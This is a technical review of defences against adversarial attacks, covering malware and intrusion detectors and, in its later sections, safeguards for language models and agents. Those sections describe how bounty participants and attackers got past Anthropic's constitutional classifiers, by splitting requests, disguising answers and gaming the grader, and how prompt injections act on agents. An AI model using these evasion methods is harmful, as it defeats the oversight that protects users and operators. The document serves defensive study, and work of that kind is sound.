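Unrealistic examples worked for botnets because both attacks exploited the same weakness. Both made their largest change to the number of bytes sent through port 443, which web traffic normally uses. For malware, PGD slightly changed almost every feature, while AIMED always changed the same 266 features, and by much larger amounts. Quadrupling the number of unrealistic malware examples made no noticeable difference.

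The malware test also showed that training on examples that satisfy a list of constraints can fail to protect a detector. The team trained the detector on examples from MoEvA2, an attack that searches for changes within such a list. Every example satisfied the list, but accuracy under AIMED was 75.75%, slightly lower than with ordinary training. The list left out much of what makes a real file work, and the examples did not resemble the changes an attacker makes to real files.

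The 95.24% for realistic training may be too favourable, because the team used AIMED for both training and testing. In the text experiments, training on TextFooler also helped against a second realistic attack. Realistic training can reduce performance on ordinary data. On another botnet, Virut, the chance that the detector ranked a botnet record above a normal one fell from 80% to 72% after training on FENCE, but only to 79% after training on PGD.

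### Comparing detectors on TabularBench

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) is a public benchmark for attacks on tabular data (data in rows and fields). It includes botnet, phishing, malware, credit-scoring and medical tasks. The botnet data have 756 fields and 360 constraints, while the credit data have 28 fields and 9 constraints. Some constraints are very simple. For instance, a host name can't be longer than the web address that contains it.

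The benchmark's attack first follows the gradient of the detector's error, as PGD does, while trying to satisfy the constraints. It then searches for further changes with MoEvA2. An example that breaks a constraint counts as a failed attack. The next table shows accuracy for some of the five network designs.

| Task | Network | Clean | Attacked | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, adversarial training |
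|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| Credit scoring | STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| Phishing | RLN | 94.4% | 10.8% | 95.2% | 56.2% |
| Phishing | STG | 93.3% | 58.0% | 94.3% | 90.0% |
| Botnets | TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Botnets | VIME | 95.1% | 40.8% | 95.1% | 94.0% |
| Malware | RLN | 95.0% | 94.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |

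Accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to security here. The two botnet detectors have almost the same clean accuracy, but the attack has no effect on one and more than halves the accuracy of the other. Adversarial training usually helps, though it severely degraded the STG credit model.

The accuracy figures seem to cover only the class an attacker would want to disguise. One adversarially trained botnet detector scored 0.2% on clean data, even though fewer than 1% of the records come from botnets and a detector that missed every botnet record would still be right on over 99% of all records. If the figures do leave out harmless records, a model that flagged nearly everything would score very well, and the table would not show its false alarms.

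The malware scores probably overstate the networks' robustness. Every network kept at least 92% accuracy under attack, even without adversarial training. But the data come from Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, in which altering real files reduced a detector's accuracy to 76.25%. That detector was a random forest, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the benchmark changes only the numerical features, and in the earlier study MoEvA2 did not reproduce AIMED's changes.

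Simonetto and colleagues also found that, with ordinary training, a network's robustness to attacks that ignore the constraints did not predict its robustness to attacks that obey them. They conclude that ignoring constraints makes detectors look more robust than they are, while Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that it exaggerates the danger. Both can be right, depending on how a tester counts examples that violate the constraints. Counting them as successful attacks makes the detector look weaker than it is, while counting them as failed attacks makes it look stronger than it would be against an attacker who obeys the constraints.

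All these scores are for a fixed limit on how much an attack can change the input. When the team raised the limit tenfold on the phishing task, the accuracy of the adversarially trained TabNet model fell from 91.8% to 0%. Adding artificial training records kept it above 40%. A size limit makes sense for a photograph that has to look unchanged, but the owner of a phishing page or a malicious program has little reason to stay within one.

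### Detectors whose score cannot fall

Attackers often hide malicious content by adding harmless material. Spammers, for example, have been adding ordinary words to their messages for over 20 years. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes how researchers cut a detector's typical score from nearly 100% to about 33% by inserting content into malicious PDF files.

Attackers can evade a detector by padding malware with harmless features if those features can cancel malicious ones. Suppose a detector gives an app 3 points for secretly sending text messages and subtracts 1 point for each feature common in harmless apps. It flags any app with a score above 0. Adding three harmless features brings the score to 0, so the app passes even though it still sends the messages.

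A monotonic classifier prevents this by design. If x and x′ are two lists of features, and no feature in x′ is lower than in x, then:

score(x′) ≥ score(x)

In the example, the detector could do this by allowing no negative weights. The app would then keep its 3 points no matter how much harmless material the attacker added. Unlike adversarial training, this protection doesn't depend on how large the change is.

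*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) explains that the features have to be monotonic too. Adding material to a file can't lower its count of suspicious strings, but it can lower a proportion. If 100 of a file's 1,000 bytes have a certain value, appending 1,000 bytes with other values cuts their share from 10% to 5%. Detectors that use such proportions therefore lose the guarantee, even if the classifier itself is monotonic.

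Substitution causes a similar problem. An attacker may replace the Windows function CreateFile with the equivalent CreateFileEx, which lowers the count for the first and raises it for the second. A feature that counts both together stays the same. Gimenez and colleagues built ERDALT, which learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It protects only against the kinds of change in those examples, so they describe it as empirically robust and don't claim certified robustness.

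They also prove that any detector that resists a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier on suitably transformed features, so monotonicity doesn't in principle rule out any robust detector. But the proof builds those features from the scores of a detector that is already robust, so it doesn't give engineers a way to find one.

Early monotonic detectors were less accurate in practice. Pierazzi and colleagues report that a Windows malware detector built by Incer and colleagues in 2018 reduced the detection rate by 13% on average and produced many false positives, and that choosing suitable features took considerable manual work. Monotonicity causes this loss of accuracy because, if an ordinary backup program encrypts files as ransomware does, none of its other features can lower its score. Engineers must then either flag the backup program or raise the threshold and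 miss some malware.

Newer work suggests that much of this drawback can be avoided. Herzog and colleagues' detector, MalSets, converts each feature of an Android app separately into a list of numbers. For each position in the list, it keeps only the largest value across all the features, and a monotonic classifier then scores the result. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower it. The conversion can be as complicated as the designers like, because adding one feature doesn't change the numbers for the others.

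MalSets was tested on apps from a collection of 224,965 Google Play apps, with a 30-month test period. None of the five families of attack evaded it, including attacks with full access to the model. It had the highest F1 score of all the detectors under attack, and it was also reported to match the best detectors on clean data.

Some of MalSets' clean performance may not come from monotonicity. Conventional detectors use a fixed list of features chosen during training, and 85% of the distinct features in the test period had not appeared in the training year. MalSets can still use new features because it processes their names with a general text model, which a detector without the monotonic design could also do.

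The guarantee covers only additions, and Herzog and colleagues leave removal and obfuscation out of scope. How much this matters depends on the attacker. Gimenez and colleagues point out that removing an imported function usually requires the source code, which the malware's author has but someone who rents the malware may not. An author can also hide code by compressing or encrypting it, although antivirus companies often treat that as suspicious in itself.

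*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) shows the trade-off in an older setting. Monotonic classifiers had higher certified accuracy against insertions into PDF files, but networks trained against both insertions and deletions were more robust when the attacker could make any change. Pierazzi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also start with a harmless app and add only a small amount of malicious code, though they left this for later work. The added code would raise the app's score, but perhaps not enough to trigger an alarm.

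### Neuro-symbolic intrusion detection

Feasibility constraints and monotonicity use a small amount of domain knowledge for a specific defensive purpose. Neuro-symbolic intrusion detectors use much more, including known attack techniques, the network's layout and the order in which intrusions usually unfold. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity* (Hakim, Adil and colleagues, 2025) reviews 103 publications, with coverage extending into 2026. Of these, 22 describe systems whose neural and logical parts are closely integrated, often through joint training, 55 describe looser combinations, and 26 describe purely neural or statistical systems, included for comparison.

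The practical case for such systems is strong. Eckhoff, Halvorsen and colleagues describe the work of a security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts, in *Experimenting with neurosymbolic AI for defending against cyber attacks*. A large company may generate tens of thousands of events a second, nearly all of them harmless. At 10,000 events a second, a detector that wrongly flags one in a million would produce about 860 false alarms a day. Knowledge of the company's systems and past incidents could help analysts dismiss many of these and connect alerts that belong to the same intrusion.

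Eckhoff and colleagues tried several combinations, including adding Logic Tensor Networks to a published intrusion-detection model. They warn that good results on synthetic data often do not carry over to real networks, where normal software also changes constantly. Hakim and colleagues report that standards for evaluating these systems are still at an early stage.

The gains reported in the review mostly concern ordinary performance. One of its main examples, KnowGraph, combines a neural network with weighted logical rules, and the review reports that it scored 91.2% on unfamiliar data, where guessing would give 50%. This is evidence that the system copes with change, but it doesn't show how well it detects an intruder who studies the detector and adjusts the traffic to evade it. Another prominent figure, a completion rate of 30.3% against 9.09% for a baseline, comes from VulnBot, which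 automates penetration testing rather than detecting intrusions.

Backdoor experiments by Corallo and colleagues give a reason to doubt that better detection will bring resistance to evasion. In those experiments, rules stopped attackers only from reaching answers that the rules excluded. An intruder wants the answer "harmless", which any usable set of rules must allow for nearly all traffic. A rule based on a trusted second source could still help. For example, a large transfer from a payroll server might count as harmless only if a separate, protected machine has a record of a scheduled backup.

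How the system uses its rules also matters. Logic Tensor Networks apply rules through the training loss, and in Melacci and colleagues' image experiments, a penalty of that kind gave little protection against a well-informed attacker. To test whether intrusion detectors do better, researchers would need to train the same detector with and without the rules, then attack both versions with feasible traffic designed by someone who knows the rules. They would also need to report false alarms, since a detector can resist evasion by flagging more of all traffic, including harmless traffic.

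## Written policies for language models and agents

For language models, the relevant knowledge is usually a written policy, such as a list of subjects the model must not help with. A program can check the fields of a network record against each other, but a message to a language model is free text, and an attacker can express the same forbidden request in many ways, such as in another language or as part of a story. Limits on the size of a change make certificates possible for images, but they are of little use for text, because one new word can reverse the meaning of a sentence and a complete rewrite can preserve it. Applying a policy also takes judgement, since people may disagree about whether a chemistry question is dangerous.

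Developers can train a classifier on examples generated from the policy, or use rules to combine the scores of several classifiers. They can also check the actions of agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or a database. An agent acts by making a tool call with a name and definite arguments, so a program can check the call much as it would check a network record.

### Training a classifier on generated examples

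Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a defence built by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It aims to stop jailbreaks that would get Claude to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team builds it as follows:

1. People write a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless categories in ordinary language. Acquiring restricted chemicals is harmful, for example, and explaining school chemistry is harmless.
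2. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for these categories, and another model removes any refusals.
3. Software varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques.
4. Two smaller or similar-sized language models learn to classify the examples, along with a pool of ordinary harmless text. One reads the user's prompt and the other reads Claude's answer.
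5. In use, the output classifier updates its estimate after every token, which is a word or part of one, and cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

Like models trained with a rule penalty, the finished classifiers have only learned a tendency to follow the constitution. They do not take it as input, so a change to it has no effect until the team generates new examples and retrains them.

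Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly all questions in a field. It estimates that 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours trying. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave. None of the 113 reports showed success on all ten questions, though nine showed success on more than six. But the prototype was not usable as a product because it also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic.

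A language model graded the answers against a checklist, and the most successful participants mainly exploited the grading. Some reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to cover many items on the checklist. Some successful attempts therefore probably revealed less than their scores suggest.

Sharma and colleagues argue that partial answers are much less useful for a long process in which every step must work. They assume a 95% chance of completing a step with a full answer and 50% with a half-detailed one. If the attacker gets full answers for 60% of steps and half-detailed ones for the rest, the average chance per step is 77%. The chance of completing ten steps is then 7%, compared with 60% if every answer were full. The calculation assumes that steps are independent and that the attacker never recovers from a mistake, although a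 real attacker could ask follow-up questions.

A later version covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers. In automated tests that included jailbreak techniques absent from its training, it reduced the attack success rate from 86% to under 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The burden on chemists is larger than this average, because the classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. All these figures come from Anthropic, and the bounty participants had not attacked this version.

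### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reports two ways around the earlier design. Attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or told the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. A classifier that reads only the answer can miss such a disguise. Disguises can also make the model less capable. Two attacks of this general kind reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other, but the difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

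The team therefore replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. This required more computation, so they added a lighter first stage that screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the protected model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no computation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which averages the probe's score with that of the larger classifier.

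Averaging the scores of the probe and the classifier works well because the two make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers.

The table compares the versions. A serious weakness is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

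| Version | Cost, earlier design = 100 | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newer design clearly uses much less computation, but its gain in security is less certain. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The versions also protected different models, and the team changed the questions and prizes between some of the tests. Attack success rate is a separate measure, and for the probe alone it was about 1.4% on a fixed collection of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts.

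Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. However, their own version of the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the new structure explains little of the drop. These rates include correct refusals, so the rate of wrongful refusals can only be lower.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without a probe, using automated tools and considerable effort. Bounty participants had found none that matched an unprotected model's detail on all eight questions. A bounty's results therefore depend on who takes part, and the published rates again come from the developer.

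### Combining risk scores through rules

A constitutional classifier has no explicit rules once it is running. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) does use explicit rules at run time, applying them to the scores of several existing classifiers. Each classifier estimates the probability that a text belongs to a category such as "self-harm" or "instructions for self-harm". Some rules link a category to the final answer, such as "self-harm is unsafe", and others link categories to each other, such as "instructions for self-harm are self-harm".

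The system considers every combination of true and false values for the categories and the final answer. It gives each combination a score:

score = probability of the combination according to the classifiers × e^(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies)

The probability that the text is unsafe is the total score of the combinations in which "unsafe" is true, divided by the total score of all combinations.

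Suppose the classifiers give "self-harm" a probability of 0.8 and "unsafe" 0.4, and the rule "self-harm is unsafe" has a weight of 2. Satisfying the rule multiplies a combination's probability by e², or 7.39.

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Probability from classifiers | Rule satisfied | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.32 | Yes | 2.36 |
| Yes | No | 0.48 | No | 0.48 |
| No | Yes | 0.08 | Yes | 0.59 |
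| No | No | 0.12 | Yes | 0.89 |

The rule raises the probability of "unsafe" from 0.4 to (2.36 + 0.59) / 4.32 = 0.68, which is above the usual threshold of 0.5. An attacker who fools the general "unsafe" classifier but not the self-harm classifier therefore fails. If both classifiers miss the request, the rule has little effect. With a self-harm probability of 0.1, it would raise the probability of "unsafe" only to 0.42.

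R²-Guard groups related categories and computes combinations only within each group, which takes about 6% of the time needed for all categories together. A team can add a category with a new classifier and a few rules, without retraining the rest. People have to write the rules, but the rules' weights can be learned from simulated scores. In Kang and Li's tests, these weights worked about as well as weights learned from real examples.

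Kang and Li tested the system themselves in 2024, on the guard models of the time, with a set of harmful requests and several published jailbreak methods. One method computed attacks against a smaller imitation of R²-Guard. The system missed an average of 1.3% of attacked requests, compared with 25.3% for the same classifiers without rules, using the highest category score. The fastest version took 1.35 seconds per text, compared with 1.34 without rules. Attacks that used another language model to rewrite requests reduced detection further, though some rewritten requests may also have become less harmful.

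The detection figures do not show how much of the gain came from flagging more text of every kind, safe or unsafe. A rule like "self-harm is unsafe", with a positive weight, can only raise the probability of "unsafe". Every request in this test was harmful, so a system that flagged all text would have scored 100%. Even without an attack, the rules raised detection from 88.3% to 100%. Separate tests on six collections of safe and unsafe text give better evidence that the rules help. They measured how well a system ranks unsafe text above safe text, which does not depend on the threshold. R²-Guard averaged 0.869, compared with 0.816 for the same classifiers without rules. Kang and Li's main results do not include the share of harmless requests refused at the threshold used in the attack tests.

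### Turning policy documents into checks on actions

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) applies weighted rules to an agent's actions. Before the agent is used, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, extracts separate policies from regulations and company handbooks and translates them into logic. It then rewrites vague rules, splits compound ones and merges duplicates, and experts may correct the result. The system groups the rules by action, so it checks a request to delete data against only the rules about deletion.

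When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent checks whether each condition in those rules is true. It can search the agent's history, answer yes-or-no questions with a trained model, or call a content filter. It then subtracts the probability of not acting from the probability of acting, and allows the action if the difference is at least a chosen limit.

Suppose a rule with weight 2 requires the user to confirm a deletion, and the user has not done so. Acting breaks the rule and not acting satisfies it, so the probabilities are 1 / (1 + e²) = 0.12 for acting and 0.88 for not acting. The difference is −0.76, and ShieldAgent would block the deletion under any reasonable limit. If training had given the rule a weight of only 0.2, the difference would be −0.10, and a limit of −0.2 would let the deletion through. Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules are wrong, and treating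 them all as hard rules would cause many false alarms. However, a legal duty of confidentiality still needs a hard rule.

The team collected 3,110 harmful runs by attacking a web agent through its stored memory or the web pages it visited, and also recorded safe runs. The ranges in the table cover both kinds of attack.

| Guard | Accuracy | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Broken rules identified | Seconds per run |
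|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o given the whole policy | 73–76% | 7–8% | 32% | 6–7 |
| GPT-4o checking one rule at a time | 82% | 15–18% | 69–75% | 75–80 |
| ShieldAgent | 90–92% | 4–6% | 88–93% | 31–34 |

ShieldAgent's developers built both the guard and the benchmark, and they report accuracy instead of an attack success rate. Their attacks targeted the protected agent and were not designed to fool ShieldAgent, which itself uses language models to judge facts.

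ShieldAgent did less well when it gave an agent live feedback during tasks. Depending on the website, the agent followed the policy in 51% to 81% of the tasks it completed, compared with 23% to 68% without a guard.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present a stricter system called FORGE. It uses hard rules written in Datalog, a logic language designed for databases, and a separate program checks every proposed action against them. FORGE also records which earlier messages and files could have influenced each action. Suppose an outside document contains a hidden instruction, and the agent then reads a confidential file and tries to email someone outside the company. One rule blocks the email:

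deny an action if it sends data outside, depends on untrusted input, and depends on confidential data

FORGE can enforce the rule without recognising the hidden instruction. The rule holds even if the attacker has completely deceived the model, as long as every relevant action goes through the check and the recorded facts are correct.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which tool results contain malicious instructions. They used a GPT-4o agent and one of the benchmark's standard attacks, which was not adapted to FORGE. In every row below, the agent saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

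| Added protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A list of permitted tools, chosen for each request | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

FORGE nearly eliminated successful attacks, but it also lowered the agent's task completion rate by 21 percentage points when there was no attack. The list of permitted tools stopped most attacks and lowered the completion rate by about half as much. FORGE increased average running time from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds, mostly because the agent retried after a refusal. In another test, the rule check itself typically took less than a millisecond.

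Part of the loss comes from how FORGE tracks influence. It treats each new message as depending on everything the model has seen in the conversation, since nobody can tell which parts the model used. This avoids missing a leak, but it can make a harmless email appear to depend on a confidential file.

### A hospital policy as a set of conditions

A hospital assistant may have the policy "disclose records only to the treating team". A classifier that reads only text can't enforce it, because the same request for blood results is proper from one doctor and improper from another. The policy depends on facts about the requester, the patient and the action:

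allow the action if the requester is treating the patient now, and every recipient is treating the patient now; otherwise deny it

Someone could deceive the model about each of these facts, so the program needs another source for them.

| Part of the policy | What the program must establish | Trusted source | How someone could deceive the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | Who is asking | Login system | A user types "I am Dr Shah" |
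| Requester | Whether that person is treating the patient now | Care-team database | A user claims to be covering a shift |
| Patient | Whose record it is | Record number, looked up in the records system | A user gives the name of a different patient |
| Action | Whether it discloses the record | The tool call and a log of what the model has read | A document describes an export as a backup |
| Action | Who will receive the record | Address in the tool call, looked up in the staff directory | A hidden instruction presents an outside address as a colleague's |

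The model still interprets the request and proposes a tool call, but the program does not use the model's conclusion that a user is a doctor when deciding whether to allow the call. Suppose a nurse from another ward asks for a record and says she is helping tonight. The login system confirms who she is, but the care-team database does not list her, so the program refuses until an authorised person adds her.

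*NOMOS* (2026) similarly bases its check only on facts from real tool results and what users have written, never on the model's own claims. This is not strict enough for the hospital policy, because users can lie about who they are. The program can use a user's words to learn what they want, but it has to get their identity from the login system. FORGE takes identities and roles from verified credentials. The program should also read the team from its specific database field, because a tool result can include free-text notes written by anyone.

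The program should apply the rule when the model tries to open a record, as well as when it tries to send one. The model can also disclose a record in its chat answer, which a check on tool calls alone does not cover, but it cannot reveal a record that the program refused to open. In the AgentDojo tests, the attacks that still had an effect under FORGE worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check.

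The care-team database serves the same purpose as the trusted context in Corallo and colleagues' backdoor experiments, so the protection works only while attackers can't change the database.

### Ambiguous terms and conflicting rules

To write the conditions, the hospital must decide whether "treating team" includes a pharmacist who checks a prescription, a specialist who gives one opinion, or a nurse whose shift ended an hour ago. A human receptionist can ask a manager about a doubtful case, but a program needs an answer in advance or an instruction to refer the case to someone. ShieldAgent automatically looks for vague rules, partly by checking whether a term closely resembles many others, and uses a language model to make those rules more concrete. This may produce a rule that a program can check, but the hospital must still decide who counts as the treating team.

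Even short technical policies can be ambiguous. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives the example of a car assistant that must close all the windows when it turns on the air conditioning "if they are open more than 20%". If one window is 50% open and another 10%, the policy could mean closing both or only the first. Rules in the paper's format apply the remedy to each item that meets a condition, which suggests that only the first window would close. Translating the policy into this format would therefore resolve an ambiguity that its author may never have noticed.

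Rules can also conflict. One hospital policy might let emergency staff see any record they need, while the treating-team rule forbids it for patients they are not yet treating. In FORGE, a rule that denies an action overrides any rule that allows it. This is a safe default for an email to a stranger, but it could delay care for an unconscious patient. The hospital would do better to add an exception for emergencies to the treating-team rule, and require the doctor to give a reason that someone reviews afterwards. The exception must depend on something other than the word "emergency" in a message, because an attacker could write that too.

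ShieldAgent tries to remove contradictions when it merges rules. If any remain, the rule with the greater weight prevails without anyone having decided that it should, so the conflict may go unnoticed.

### Errors in translation and gaps in examples

Language models can now translate policies into code cheaply. *ActPlane* (2026) describes an agent that turned 607 policies into rules for an operating system. All the rules compiled, meaning the software accepted them as valid code, and only two needed a second attempt. Each policy cost $0.028 to translate, compared with an estimated $11 for an engineer to write one rule.

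However, a rule can compile and still misstate the policy. Palumbo and colleagues list errors such as omitted clauses, rules with no basis in the policy, and misrepresented conditions. In the hospital example, a translator might write a rule that checks whether someone has ever treated the patient instead of whether they are treating the patient now. The program would run without errors and give former staff access for years. The rule might also check the requester but not the recipient, so a treating doctor could send a record to anyone.

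Palumbo and colleagues look for such errors by checking whether every requirement in the policy has a rule and every rule has a basis in the policy. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) also translates each finished rule back into English and compares it with the original sentence. A translation that read "Staff who have treated the patient may see the record" would reveal the mistake about former staff. A person reviews the rules that these checks flag before those rules take effect. Because a language model makes the comparison, it can miss an error, particularly if the original sentence was ambiguous.

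Translating the same policy more than once can also produce different rules. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) acknowledges that repeated runs on one sentence may give different results, even with format checks and automatic tests. A team can avoid this by translating the policy once, reviewing the rules and keeping that version in use. The car assistant instead translates its policy at the start of each conversation, so it picks up changes immediately but leaves no time for a person to review the rules.

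A classifier trained on generated examples doesn't need the policy translated into logic, but it can learn the policy incorrectly if the examples leave something out. Sharma and colleagues removed the examples generated from the harmless categories and kept only a general pool of harmless text. The classifiers then detected far fewer attacks at the same false-alarm rate, because they had no close comparisons to learn the boundary from. Restoring those examples improved robustness by over 40%.

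Adding more examples doesn't always improve a classifier. When training the chemical-weapons classifiers, the team left out automatically generated attacks because the supposedly harmless examples among them were too similar to the forbidden categories and blurred the distinction. Gaps in the examples are also harder to find than a missing rule, because a reviewer can notice that a list of rules omits recipients but can't read a classifier's parameters that way.

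### The case for using fewer rules

Learned judgement is unavoidable for many harms. No database lists which sentences encourage self-harm, and R²-Guard's rules depend entirely on classifiers that learned from examples to recognise such sentences. A classifier without explicit rules can also do nearly as well as R²-Guard on familiar data. On ToxicChat, a collection of user messages, the small model ToxicChat-T5 scored 0.885 in Kang and Li's tests and took 0.06 seconds per text, while the faster version of R²-Guard scored 0.909 and took 1.35 seconds. The gap was wider on unfamiliar data. ToxicChat-T5 scored 0.607 and R²-Guard 0.757 on a set of closely matched safe and unsafe sentences that Kang and Li wrote to be difficult.

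Another option is to give a capable model the policy and let it reason about each case. This avoids translation errors, lets policy edits take effect immediately, and allows the model to consider a rule's purpose in unusual cases. But this approach did poorly in the published comparisons. In the ShieldAgent tests, GPT-4o with the whole policy identified only 32% of the broken rules. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to act as a classifier, was less robust, refused more ordinary requests and cost more to run than the smaller trained classifiers.

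Those comparisons used models from 2024, and newer ones follow written policies much better. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE with three of these, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on customer-service tasks without an attacker. All the agents had the policy in writing. Adding FORGE raised the average share of tasks completed correctly from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline, but only from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. Gemini did slightly worse with FORGE on the airline tasks. Separate rules may therefore help less with ordinary compliance as models improve.

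Even a perfect reasoner can't tell from a typed message whether the sender is Dr Shah, so better reasoning does not solve the hospital's problem. A sensible design lets models judge meaning, such as whether a question seeks help with a weapon, and has a separate program check identities, permissions and destinations against trusted records. Some policies need both. If a doctor may share a record only "for a good clinical reason", the program can enforce who receives it, but a model still has to judge the reason, and someone could deceive it.

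## Testing the system and keeping its rules correct

A hospital that installs such a program, or a carmaker that adds an octagon check, has to test whether the rules make its system safer. It then has to keep the rules correct as its field changes and prevent attackers from altering them.

### Five tests in order

Papers that report gains from domain knowledge often compare two systems that differ in several ways. A team can separate the causes of a gain by running five tests in this order.

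| Test | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| The data-only model | The rules stopped the attack, when it would have failed anyway |
| The same model with rules | The rules caused the gain, when a better network did |
| The same model with deliberately wrong rules | The knowledge caused the gain, when any extra penalty or rejection step would have |
| The data-only model with equal extra labels and computing | The rules caused the gain, when the labels collected for them did |
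| Attackers who know the rules and target the whole system | The system is secure, when the attack ignored half of it |

The backdoor experiments by Corallo and colleagues show why the data-only test needs care. FTrojan failed on the arithmetic tasks even without rules, so they checked their setup by trying the same settings on plain digit recognition. There, FTrojan succeeded in 60% of cases on average, compared with under 2% on the arithmetic tasks, but it was still unreliable, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points between runs.

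How testers count successful attacks also needs checking. In the multiplication results, the failed FTrojan attack still has a success rate of 19% for target 0 and 4% for target 24. Of the 100 possible digit pairs, 19 multiply to 0 and 4 multiply to 24. The published rates therefore seem to include inputs whose correct answer was already the target, although the paper's definition excludes them. Testers can catch this by measuring the success rate on unaltered inputs, where it should be close to zero.

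A single run can also be misleading. BadNet's average success rate against the ordinary network for target 13 was 60%, with a standard deviation of 49 points over five runs. Those figures are consistent with an attack that worked almost perfectly in three runs and failed in the other two.

An attack that is too weak can make rules appear to reduce security. On the addition task, the untargeted WaNet attack succeeded in 86% of cases against the system with rules and 56% against the ordinary network. When the team made the attack warp the images more strongly, the rates on validation data were 88% and 86%, because the weaker attack had not taken full effect in the ordinary network. Testers should therefore try several strengths and repeat each test. This is practical for small models, since Corallo and colleagues' roughly 7,780 runs took about 650 hours on consumer graphics cards, or five minutes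 each.

For the wrong-rules test, a team might replace "stop signs are octagonal" with "stop signs are round", keeping the number and form of the rules the same. It should also adjust the thresholds so that the true and false rules reject the same share of clean inputs. Otherwise the false rules could score higher just by rejecting more inputs. Under Melacci and colleagues' scoring, a rule that rejected every image would score 100% under attack. The test also shows how much damage to expect if a true rule later becomes false.

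Most of an apparent gain can disappear when the compared systems have equal labels and computing, as happened with CARE on PDF malware. A fair baseline for KEMLP would be a vote among 19 data-only networks, one for each of KEMLP's models, trained with the same extra labels.

In the last test, the attackers should have the rules, their weights and the alarm thresholds, and be free to attack both the detectors and the main model. A certified system also needs this test, because its certificate covers only small changes.

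The testers should also gradually remove the limit on what the attackers may change. With no limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a speed limit sign with a picture of a stop sign, so the attack's success rate should approach 100%. If it doesn't, the attack is probably faulty. The exception is a target with a reachability of 0, because the rules exclude it whatever the picture shows.

### What a low false-alarm rate means in practice

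Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which 10 are attacks. Its check catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate inputs.

- true alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- false alarms: 999,990 × 0.005 = about 5,000

Only one alarm in about 557 is a real attack. If the service blocks everything the check flags, it refuses 5,000 legitimate inputs a day to stop 9 attacks. Blocking is worthwhile only if stopping an attack prevents more than about 556 times the harm that a wrongful refusal causes.

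Human review avoids most of the wrongful refusals but takes time. At 30 seconds an alarm, reviewers would need about 42 hours a day, or more than five eight-hour shifts. Review is cheaper when examining an alarm costs less than refusing a legitimate input. For example, if a wrongly refused payment costs a shop $5 and a review costs 25 cents, blocking costs about $25,000 a day and review about $1,250. For comments on a website, blocking may be the better choice, since the writer can reword a refused comment in a few seconds. Reviewers will also miss some attacks that blocking would have stopped.

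A second check can shorten the queue. If it keeps 95% of the true alarms and removes 98% of the false ones, reviewers see 8 or 9 real attacks and 100 false alarms a day, which take less than an hour to review. This assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, which the team has to test against an attacker who is trying to fool both.

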